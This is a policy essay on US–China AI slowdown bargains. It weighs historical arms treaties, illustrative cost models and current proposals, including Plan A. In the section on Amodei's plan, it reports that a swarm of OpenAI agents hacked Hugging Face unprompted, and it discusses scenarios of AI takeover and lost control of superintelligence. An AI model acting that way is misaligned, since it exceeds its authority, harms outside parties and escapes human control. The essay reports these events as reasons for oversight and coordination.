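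A dovish president can overcome this by winning over a hawkish senator who knows the subject. Other senators can learn something about the treaty's safety from that senator's support, even if the president openly made concessions to get it, because a hawk would demand more to support a dangerous treaty than a safe one. The usual concession is more spending on forces that the treaty does not cover.

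| Treaty and president | Senate vote | What the president offered |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), Nixon | 88–2 | A submarine and a bomber that Nixon wanted anyway |
| SALT II (1979), Carter | None | A rise of about 4% in defence spending |
| Moscow Treaty (2002), George W. Bush | 95–0 | Very little |
| New START (2010), Obama | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear forces |

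Jimmy Carter nearly won Senate approval for the SALT II arms control treaty. Senator Sam Nunn wanted defence spending to grow by 4% to 5% a year in real terms, and Carter raised his proposed increase from 3% to about 4%. Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. One historian of the debate thinks it would have passed if the Senate had voted in August 1979.

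Four treaties are a small sample, and relations with Moscow were also worse in 1979 and 2010 than in 1972 and 2002. But the bargaining that Kreps and colleagues describe is well documented, and it shows that a president can win support for an unpopular concession by offering something in return.

An AI agreement would probably require more compensation for interest groups than an arms control agreement. Few groups lobby on arms control, whereas many seek compensation over trade deals, and AI looks more like trade. Some payments could also offset the concession. If a president gave up two months of AI lead but won over hawks with a military computing programme that added one month back, China would have gained only one month. Money to protect hospitals and power grids from hackers would be better, because it would appeal to many hawks without adding much to the leading state's ability to attack.

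### The companies that own the lead

Charles Evans Hughes could offer to scrap American battleships in 1921 because the government owned them, whereas private companies hold most of the American lead in AI.

*Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI together, would open up nearly all AI research. An employee of the evaluation group METR, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, likes the idea but admits that it would mean forcing very powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property. It would also require the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China.

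Companies already resist much smaller disclosures. When METR collected information for a public report on the risk of losing control of AI, company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a few people at METR could see everything. Companies this careful with a friendly evaluator would resist much more strongly if asked to show the same material to Chinese competitors.

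The government could compensate the companies, and might have to. The US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. Paying several leading AI companies for their research could cost far more than the $85 billion that Barack Obama promised.

Some companies would gain from certain concessions. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Huang, its CEO, still stands by the idea. Chip sales therefore have a powerful corporate sponsor, which research openness lacks, but they are also among the riskier concessions.

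AI companies may also accept a burden more readily if their competitors must bear it too. Dario Amodei has asked Congress to impose new safety rules on all frontier AI companies. But his proposals met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

The AI industry has also warned Washington for years against losing ground to China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill would let China take the lead. The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political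 fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China gain AI superiority.

The race may be real even if companies profit from lobbying about it. Transformer discloses that its main funder supported CSET and RAND, which it describes as influential in the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China. Even so, talk of a race makes a concession harder to arrange in both the United States and China. An American politician who has promised victory will struggle to explain why the country should give up some of its lead. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

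### Terms that Beijing wants and Washington rejects

In July 2026 the newsletter writer Dave Friedman argued in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is least likely to accept the terms Beijing would find most attractive. China would want access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, and would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Better inspections would not help, because the two sides would still disagree about who should be ahead.

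He also doubts that a frightened president could impose a deal. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts decide property disputes, and individual states have a say over construction and energy.

When the two countries bargain only over the lead itself, Friedman is right almost by definition, since every month China gains is a month the United States loses. The atomic talks of 1946 also support him, because the Soviet government rejected terms that American senators could accept. But the Washington naval treaty is a strong counterexample. Hughes offered to scrap the ships that Britain and Japan had most reason to fear, and the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to one. The treaty saved American taxpayers money, and they could see their rivals scrapping ships too. An AI slowdown would not save them money, but it could include a visible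 concession from China at the same time.

Friedman's account of China also weakens his argument. He suggests that Chinese leaders might prefer less capable AI under their own control to a share in a better international project. If so, they might value limits that make it harder for the United States to attack or coerce them more than access to American algorithms. Some of those limits would cost American AI companies nothing. Congress might still object to restrictions on American weapons, but it would face less pressure from the industry.

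Friedman thinks some cooperation is possible. He recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, backed by domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership. These aims conflict, because Congress will more readily approve a step it can reverse, but China has less reason to rely on such a step.

### Getting an offer passed and making it last

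Domestic resistance also limits how much of its lead a state can give up. Suppose China would acquiesce in return for two months of the American lead, and the United States could give up three and still benefit, but Congress would allow only one. The United States then misses a beneficial bargain unless the president can persuade Congress to give more or China to take less. Resistance sometimes helps in negotiations with China, because a president who can honestly say that the Senate will go no further may get better terms. However, Kreps and colleagues point out that a senator can demand further concessions after the president has signed.

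A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties by making an executive agreement instead, but the next president can abandon it just as easily, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal. A treaty is only somewhat safer. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty almost unanimously, and it lasted 30 years, but George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking for a vote.

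Secrecy can work for a small concession that a president can finish quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. They were gone by April 1963, and officials hid the bargain from the public for many years. A president could hardly hide a slowdown at several AI companies from the thousands of people who work there. A secret promise would also be easier to break, because voters and other governments could not object if they had never heard of it, and a new president might not feel bound by it.

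A hard fight to pass a concession may not show that a president is sincere. The president goes through the fight whether or not the state later keeps its promise, so an aggressive leader might accept it too. A difficult vote is better evidence about the politicians who may hold power next.

Suppose the United States will hold two presidential elections before it becomes dominant, and the opposition has an even chance of winning each. If an opposition president would certainly abandon the promise and use American dominance against China, the promise has a 75% chance of failing. The rival in the earlier example would tolerate a risk of only 25%. If enough of the opposition had voted for the deal that an opposition president would have only a one-in-five chance of abandoning it, the risk would fall to 19%.

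A president would therefore do well to involve the opposition before the terms are final. In 1921 Warren Harding put the Senate leaders of both parties, Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood, on the American delegation to the Washington conference. Lodge and Underwood were among the people best placed to block the naval treaty when it reached the Senate a few months later, but they had helped to negotiate it.

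## Calculating the amount and comparing current proposals

A leading state can add up what a sacrifice would gain it and compare the total with what the sacrifice would cost. The sacrifice is worthwhile if

(fall in the chance of attack × loss from war) + other gains from acquiescence > value of the months given up + expected loss from exploitation.

Nobody has measured these quantities for the United States and China, so every number in this example is invented. The leader loses 100 units in a war. Acquiescence also brings it 4 units through less sabotage, less theft and a calmer race, while it loses 2 units on average from exploitation. Giving up *m* months of lead loses it 0.05 × *m*² units. A sensible leader gives up its least useful months first, so the loss rises from 0.05 units for the first month to 0.95 for the tenth. The leader starts with a lead of 24 months, the most that Anthropic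 thinks Washington might be able to lock in.

| | Attack risk falls from 10% to 2% | Attack risk falls from 2% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the lower risk of war | 8 | 1.5 |
| Other gains from acquiescence | 4 | 4 |
| Total gain | 12 | 5.5 |
| Left to spend on months, after exploitation | 10 | 3.5 |
| Largest worthwhile sacrifice | About 14 months | About 8 months |
| Net result of giving up nine months | +5.95 | −0.55 |

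If the rival needs at least nine months to be convinced, a deal exists in the first case but not in the second. Giving up nine months loses the leader 4.05 units, or 6.05 with exploitation included. The 6.05 total is well below the gain of 12 in the first case but slightly above the gain of 5.5 in the second.

The nine-month deal is worth making if it lowers the chance of attack by just over two percentage points or more. Analysts disagree about that chance by far more than two points, so two careful governments could do the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions. When the risk of war is low, most of the gain comes from the 4 units for sabotage, theft and racing, which are somewhat easier to estimate.

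In the first case, the leader should give up at most 14 months of its lead, and giving up that much would gain it almost nothing. It would much rather give up nine, the fewest the rival would accept, but it may not know the rival's minimum. Suppose it thinks the minimum is equally likely to be seven, eight, nine, ten or 11 months, and it can make only one offer. If it offers less than the minimum, it gains nothing and still loses the months it offered and the 2 units for exploitation.

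| Months offered | Chance of convincing the rival | Average result for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20% | −2.05 |
| 9 | 60% | +1.15 |
| 11 | 100% | +3.95 |
| 12 | 100% | +2.80 |

The leader does best by offering 11 months, two more than its average guess. Giving up the eleventh month loses the leader about 1 unit but adds 20 percentage points to its chance of gaining 12 units, which is worth 2.4. A small, cautious offer is the worst choice in the table, because the leader is likely to give up those months and be attacked anyway. Real negotiators can ask questions and make second offers, which would lower the best offer.

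### What moves the two limits

The leader's upper limit depends on every number in the sum.

| Change to the example | Limit if attack risk falls from 10% to 2% | Limit if attack risk falls from 2% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 months | 8.4 months |
| War costs 200 instead of 100 | 19.0 months | 10.0 months |
| The other gains disappear | 11.0 months | No sacrifice is worthwhile |
| Each month costs twice as much | 10.0 months | 5.9 months |
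| Exploitation costs 5 instead of 2 | 11.8 months | 3.2 months |

A leader that fears a serious risk of war can find a nine-month deal worthwhile even if it misjudges whether the rival will exploit the concession. A leader that sees little risk of war would need to be fairly sure that the rival will not exploit the concession and that sabotage and theft will decline.

The American lead is also much closer to eight months than to 24. If the leader's loss depends on the share of its lead that it gives up, the two limits shrink proportionally to 4.7 months and 2.8 months. Even the first is probably too high, because it would leave a lead of 3.3 months, and the defenders in the earlier example needed five to repair their systems. A smooth curve like this one understates the loss from giving up the months that defence depends on, so two or three months is a more realistic limit for a lead of this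 size.

The minimum lead the leader must give up depends on the rival. In the game that Patell and Guest describe, the rival waits if it sees no more than a 25% risk that the leader will become dominant and abuse its position. Suppose the rival believes that a 24-month lead has an 80% chance of turning into dominance, that every three months given up lower that chance by ten percentage points, and that the leader is as likely to be aggressive as restrained. The risk of abuse then starts at 40%. To reduce it to 25%, the leader has to lower the chance of dominance to 50%, which means giving up nine months of its lead.

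| Change to the rival's situation | Smallest believable sacrifice |
|---|---|
| None | 9 months |
| A penalty deters one in five aggressive leaders | About 5 months |
| The rival sees a 60% chance that the leader is aggressive | 11.5 months |
| Sabotage that costs the rival 5 would stop the leader as surely as a war that costs it 20 | About 20 months |

The penalty reduces the concession by almost four months, to five months, which the leader can accept in both versions of the example, including the one where nine months was too much. If aggressive leaders' gains are spread evenly, as in the earlier example, a penalty of 20 would deter one in five of them. A restrained leader expects never to incur the penalty, so agreeing to one has little downside.

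Sabotage has the opposite effect. A rival that can sabotage the leader easily and effectively would want it to give up about 20 months of its lead, more than the leader should concede in any version of the example. The leader has to make sabotage harder to carry out or worse for the rival before a concession can work.

Domestic politics adds a third limit. If Congress will allow at most six months, the nine-month deal fails, even though it would leave the United States 5.95 units better off in the first case. A president could use up to that amount to win over opponents and still come out ahead. Alternatively, the president could ask Congress for a penalty and a five-month concession, which fits under the cap. Legislators may dislike a penalty too, but their voters would bear it only if the country broke its word.

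### Slowing down without giving up the lead

Three proposals from the second half of 2026 would have the United States give up very different things. Dario Amodei's is the most cautious about China. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

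He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

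Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with evaluators by November. That month, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the pace of development, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over building better AI. He suggested, for example, waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

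In September Amodei wrote that companies could do all this without sacrificing the American lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also urged Washington to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The November essay again supported both talks with China and keeping export controls in place.

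The plan might still reduce the United States' lead. If American companies waited 90 days while Chinese companies kept working, and a third of China's pace depended on new American models, each wait would shrink the lead by about two months. But tighter chip controls could restore those months. To Beijing, the United States would seem to be offering safety talks while trying to keep China behind.

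China's commerce ministry rejected the September essay. Experts quoted in the state-run Global Times thought that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop shared the aim of containing China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. In Washington, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. If a plan designed to protect the American lead meets this response, the number of months that domestic politics would let the United States openly give up may be close to zero.

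Most of Amodei's plan would make American AI safer whatever China did, which a leading state should want anyway, so it would be unfair to judge the plan only as an offer to China. Still, it offers Beijing very little in return for acquiescence. The outside evaluators could help if they also reported to the Chinese government, but that is a much larger step than letting them report to Americans.

In November, Amodei called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that by 7 December he would support a pause that included a verifiable global freeze with China, but still warned against the United States delaying alone. A mutual freeze would leave the United States ahead, as Churchill's naval holiday would have left Britain ahead of Germany. It would also stop the lead from growing, and a rival that fears the coming shift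 in power might value that more than safety talks.

### Trading away the threat to hold China back

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to throttle China's AI progress, and to use that threat to obtain a deal in which both countries slow down. They made a gentler proposal in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), in which the two governments would jointly back a single laboratory. This would have removed the race between them and much of the lead.

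The United States could slow China's AI progress by stopping chip smuggling and taking the other measures that Anthropic thinks might extend the American lead to between 12 and 24 months.

If the United States leads by eight months today and would lead by 24 with full throttling, it could promise to limit the throttling so that the lead grows only to 15. It would be giving up nine months that it does not yet have, much as Charles Evans Hughes offered in 1921 to scrap unfinished battleships. Congress would probably accept this more readily than a cut in the existing lead. The offer would also address the rival's main fear, which is that the leader's power will grow.

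It might not be enough. Giving up all 16 potential months would cost 12.8 units in the example, more than the 10 that the leader has to spend even when the risk of war is high. And if Salib is right that China will refuse permanent second place, Beijing may want a real chance to catch up rather than just an unchanged gap.

The threat itself is risky because a rival that expects new controls to cripple it has reason to act before they take effect. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil. The Japanese navy could not fight for long without American fuel, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than five months later. The parallel is loose because China has its own energy and a growing chip industry, but a public threat to throttle could still provoke the sabotage that a deal is supposed to prevent.

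China would also have to believe that the throttling would stop if it agreed, and the survey by Cebul and colleagues suggests that a powerful country's assurances are hard to trust. Washington has been tightening its chip controls while talking to Beijing, which gives China reason to expect more controls whatever it does. If the United States imposes most of the possible restrictions before negotiating, it can still offer to lift them, but lifting controls that companies and Congress are used to is harder than not imposing them.

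Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes the United States as facing a choice between trading controls away in deals with China and enforcing them properly. Rhodium's analysts think a middle course is more likely. That would be bad for Salib's plan, because leaky controls antagonise China without giving it much to fear.

Leaky controls could also make a future deal harder to verify. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who wants a US–China agreement, would either repeal the controls or enforce them. He points out that smuggling could leave the Chinese government itself unsure where all its chips are. If China later wanted a deal, it might then be unable to prove that it had no secret project, even if it had none.

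### Plan A

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In this long scenario, the American government makes wise choices and other governments pursue their own interests. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announced the scenario, calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the scenario, the deal starts in 2029. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China declare their computing power and pause all new training, then let it resume under joint rules after long negotiations. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would check on each other by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, tracing an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and moving those to data centres that both sides could inspect.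 The project calculates that a secret programme using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

AI companies would publish their algorithms, their training methods and live records of what their research data centres were doing. They would keep the weights of finished models private, so that terrorists could not strip out the safeguards and secret projects could not run the models. Both governments would raise a common limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at roughly the level of the best human experts until researchers knew how to make smarter AI safe.

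In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that month, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in computing power, which the deal would help to lock in. He calls giving up the algorithmic lead "a serious concession to China" and thinks it is one reason Beijing might accept. He would let negotiators add or remove concessions until both sides could agree.

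The size of the sacrifice is uncertain, because the American lead in algorithms may already be small. Kokotajlo himself assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American AI companies and already gets much of their research. If so, the United States would lose little by publishing it, but China would also gain little. Publication would help China most if American companies made a major discovery and kept it secret, which is also when they would be most reluctant to publish.

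Published research is valuable as a concession because the United States could never take it back. China would keep the algorithms even if a later U.S. president abandoned the deal. That permanence also makes the concession easy to exploit, although China would still have fewer chips to run the algorithms on.

Sharing knowledge would not by itself keep the United States and China level. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If the two economies started at equal size, the American one would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. Plan A therefore confines the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties can monitor.

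#### Destroying the new computing power

Data centres keep multiplying while a slowdown deal lasts, so if the deal collapsed, the two countries could race much faster than before. In Kokotajlo's illustration, a country one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Plan A therefore requires each country to be able to destroy the computing power that the other has built since the deal began.

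It has two ways of doing this. New chips could need a regular code from the rival country and stop working without it. Or each country could build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The owners would presumably wreck their chips rather than let the rival take them. Kokotajlo would use both methods and accept other hosts if those two countries refused.

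This is a version of the escrow that Patell and Guest consider. The penalty grows with the AI economy, which addresses the worry that a deposit might become trivial to a much richer country. Unlike the loss of a deposit held by a neutral host, the penalty would probably hit both sides, because if China destroyed America's new data centres, the United States would be likely to destroy China's.

The researcher Tom Davidson has argued that this makes the threat weaker than nuclear deterrence. A country that launches a nuclear attack knows that its enemy will probably strike back, but one that cheats on Plan A can hope that its rival will do nothing, because punishing it would wreck the rival's own economy.

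Some invented numbers illustrate how serious this is. Suppose that abuse of American dominance would do China 80 units of harm, as before, and that losing its new data centres would do it 30. China should then use the switch only if it thinks the risk of abuse is above 37.5%. If the data centres were worth 60 units to China ten years later, the threshold would rise to 75%. The penalty for the United States would have grown too, but China would be less willing to impose it.

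Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. A new president might decide that superintelligence had become safe and press ahead, and other countries might be too worried about their economies to stop it. He answers that they would hold back only if, after years of open research, they thought things would probably turn out well, and he considers that much better than an uncontrolled race. He wants the switch to be expensive to use so that nobody uses it over a tariff. That is reasonable for ordinary disputes, but it means the United States could get away with taking risks that China strongly objected to.

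Davidson instead proposes banning new data centres and letting algorithms improve. If the deal collapsed, both countries would need time to build data centres, so the race would restart more slowly. Kokotajlo would be happy with this version, but he prefers his own because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and some safety methods may need much more computing power. Davidson's version would appeal to a leader concerned with credibility because it does not require a frightened government to damage its own economy to punish a broken promise.

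#### Checking, politics and order

People who want a slowdown also disagree about how much openness it needs. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that the two countries could verify a deal without new technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Kokotajlo does not trust ordinary auditors, because a company might race between their visits or disguise dangerous work as safety research in a way that only an expert would notice. If the records were public, rival companies would have a strong incentive to find the danger and point it out.

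He may be right about which method catches more. But auditors would need to see a company's secrets and would not publish them, so the United States would give up far less of its lead. If comprehensive audits reassured China nearly as well, they would be the better choice. Nobody has yet tried either method between two rival powers.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the odds of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. They expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Friedman's objection, that Washington will refuse what attracts Beijing, applies to this plan more than to the other two. Kokotajlo thinks China would also resist for now, because its leaders probably believe time is on their side. They might change their minds once they saw that the American advantage in chips would keep them behind.

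A deal might not last, either. The project has run about 100 war games, roughly ten of which began with the United States and China already interested in a deal. These went much better on average, but some failed badly. In one, the players restricted computing power without opening up research and made little progress on safety. A new administration then removed the limits, raced to superintelligence and lost control of it. War games reflect the beliefs of the people who design and play them, but the change of government that led to this failure is an ordinary event.

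Kokotajlo has changed his mind since publishing the plan, and now thinks that the United States should regulate its own AI industry first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that American officials would be more convincing at a summit if they had already accepted limits on their own companies than if those companies were still racing ahead. One rule he suggests would make companies spend 80% of their computing budget on serving customers and 20% on research and training, which might now take about half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%.

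If a third of China's pace depends on American models, a year under that rule would shorten the United States' lead by two to four months. It can give up about two months of an eight-month lead, but four is too many. The rule would be weak evidence of American intentions, but it would reduce the coming shift in power and be easy to tighten or relax.

### The proposals side by side

The table includes the strategy of keeping the whole lead and accepting binding limits on its use. Anthropic's advice not to squander the American advantage would allow this strategy.

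| Proposal | What the United States gives up | What it asks of China | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing | Some speed, but no chips and, if all goes well, none of its lead | Cooperation on safety, and a verifiable freeze before any full pause | China gets little that would make it feel safer |
| Salib's trade | The option of holding China back further | A slowdown by both countries | The threat could provoke an attack, and China may not believe that it will end |
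| Plan A | Its lead in algorithms, and sole control of its new data centres | The same openness and limits, and acceptance of an American lead in chips | China may not dare to punish a breach, and American companies would fight the deal |
| Keep the lead but bind its use | The freedom to use dominance against rivals | To stand aside while the United States becomes dominant | Nobody has yet arranged a penalty large enough to hold a dominant state |

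The example from the start of this section shows roughly how months trade off against penalties. If the United States gives up no months, the rival sees an 80% chance of American dominance and will wait only if penalties deter at least 37.5% of aggressive leaders, which a penalty of 37.5 would do. The United States could therefore satisfy the same rival with nine months of its lead alone, a penalty of 37.5 alone, or about five months and a penalty of 20.

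| Months given up | Cost to a leader that keeps its word | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| About 5 | 1.4 | 20 |
| 9 | 4.05 | 0 |

On these numbers, a restrained leader should use penalties as far as it can and make up the rest by giving up months of its lead. But this rate holds only if the rival expects the penalty to be enforced. If the rival thought that a dominant United States had an even chance of escaping it, the leader would have to put up 75 in penalties instead of 37.5. The leader loses more by giving up months of lead, but it cannot quietly take them back once the rival has caught up by two months.

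The proposals are also more compatible than their supporters' disagreements suggest. Washington could slow its own companies modestly, as both Amodei and Kokotajlo want, and offer not to impose further chip controls while China slowed its companies too. It could put some of its new data centres within a rival's reach without publishing every algorithm. This package might shorten the existing lead by two or three months, and each part would still be somewhat useful if the next one failed.

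It would have to start soon. Plan A's agreement begins in 2029, but Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated its own research by the end of 2028.
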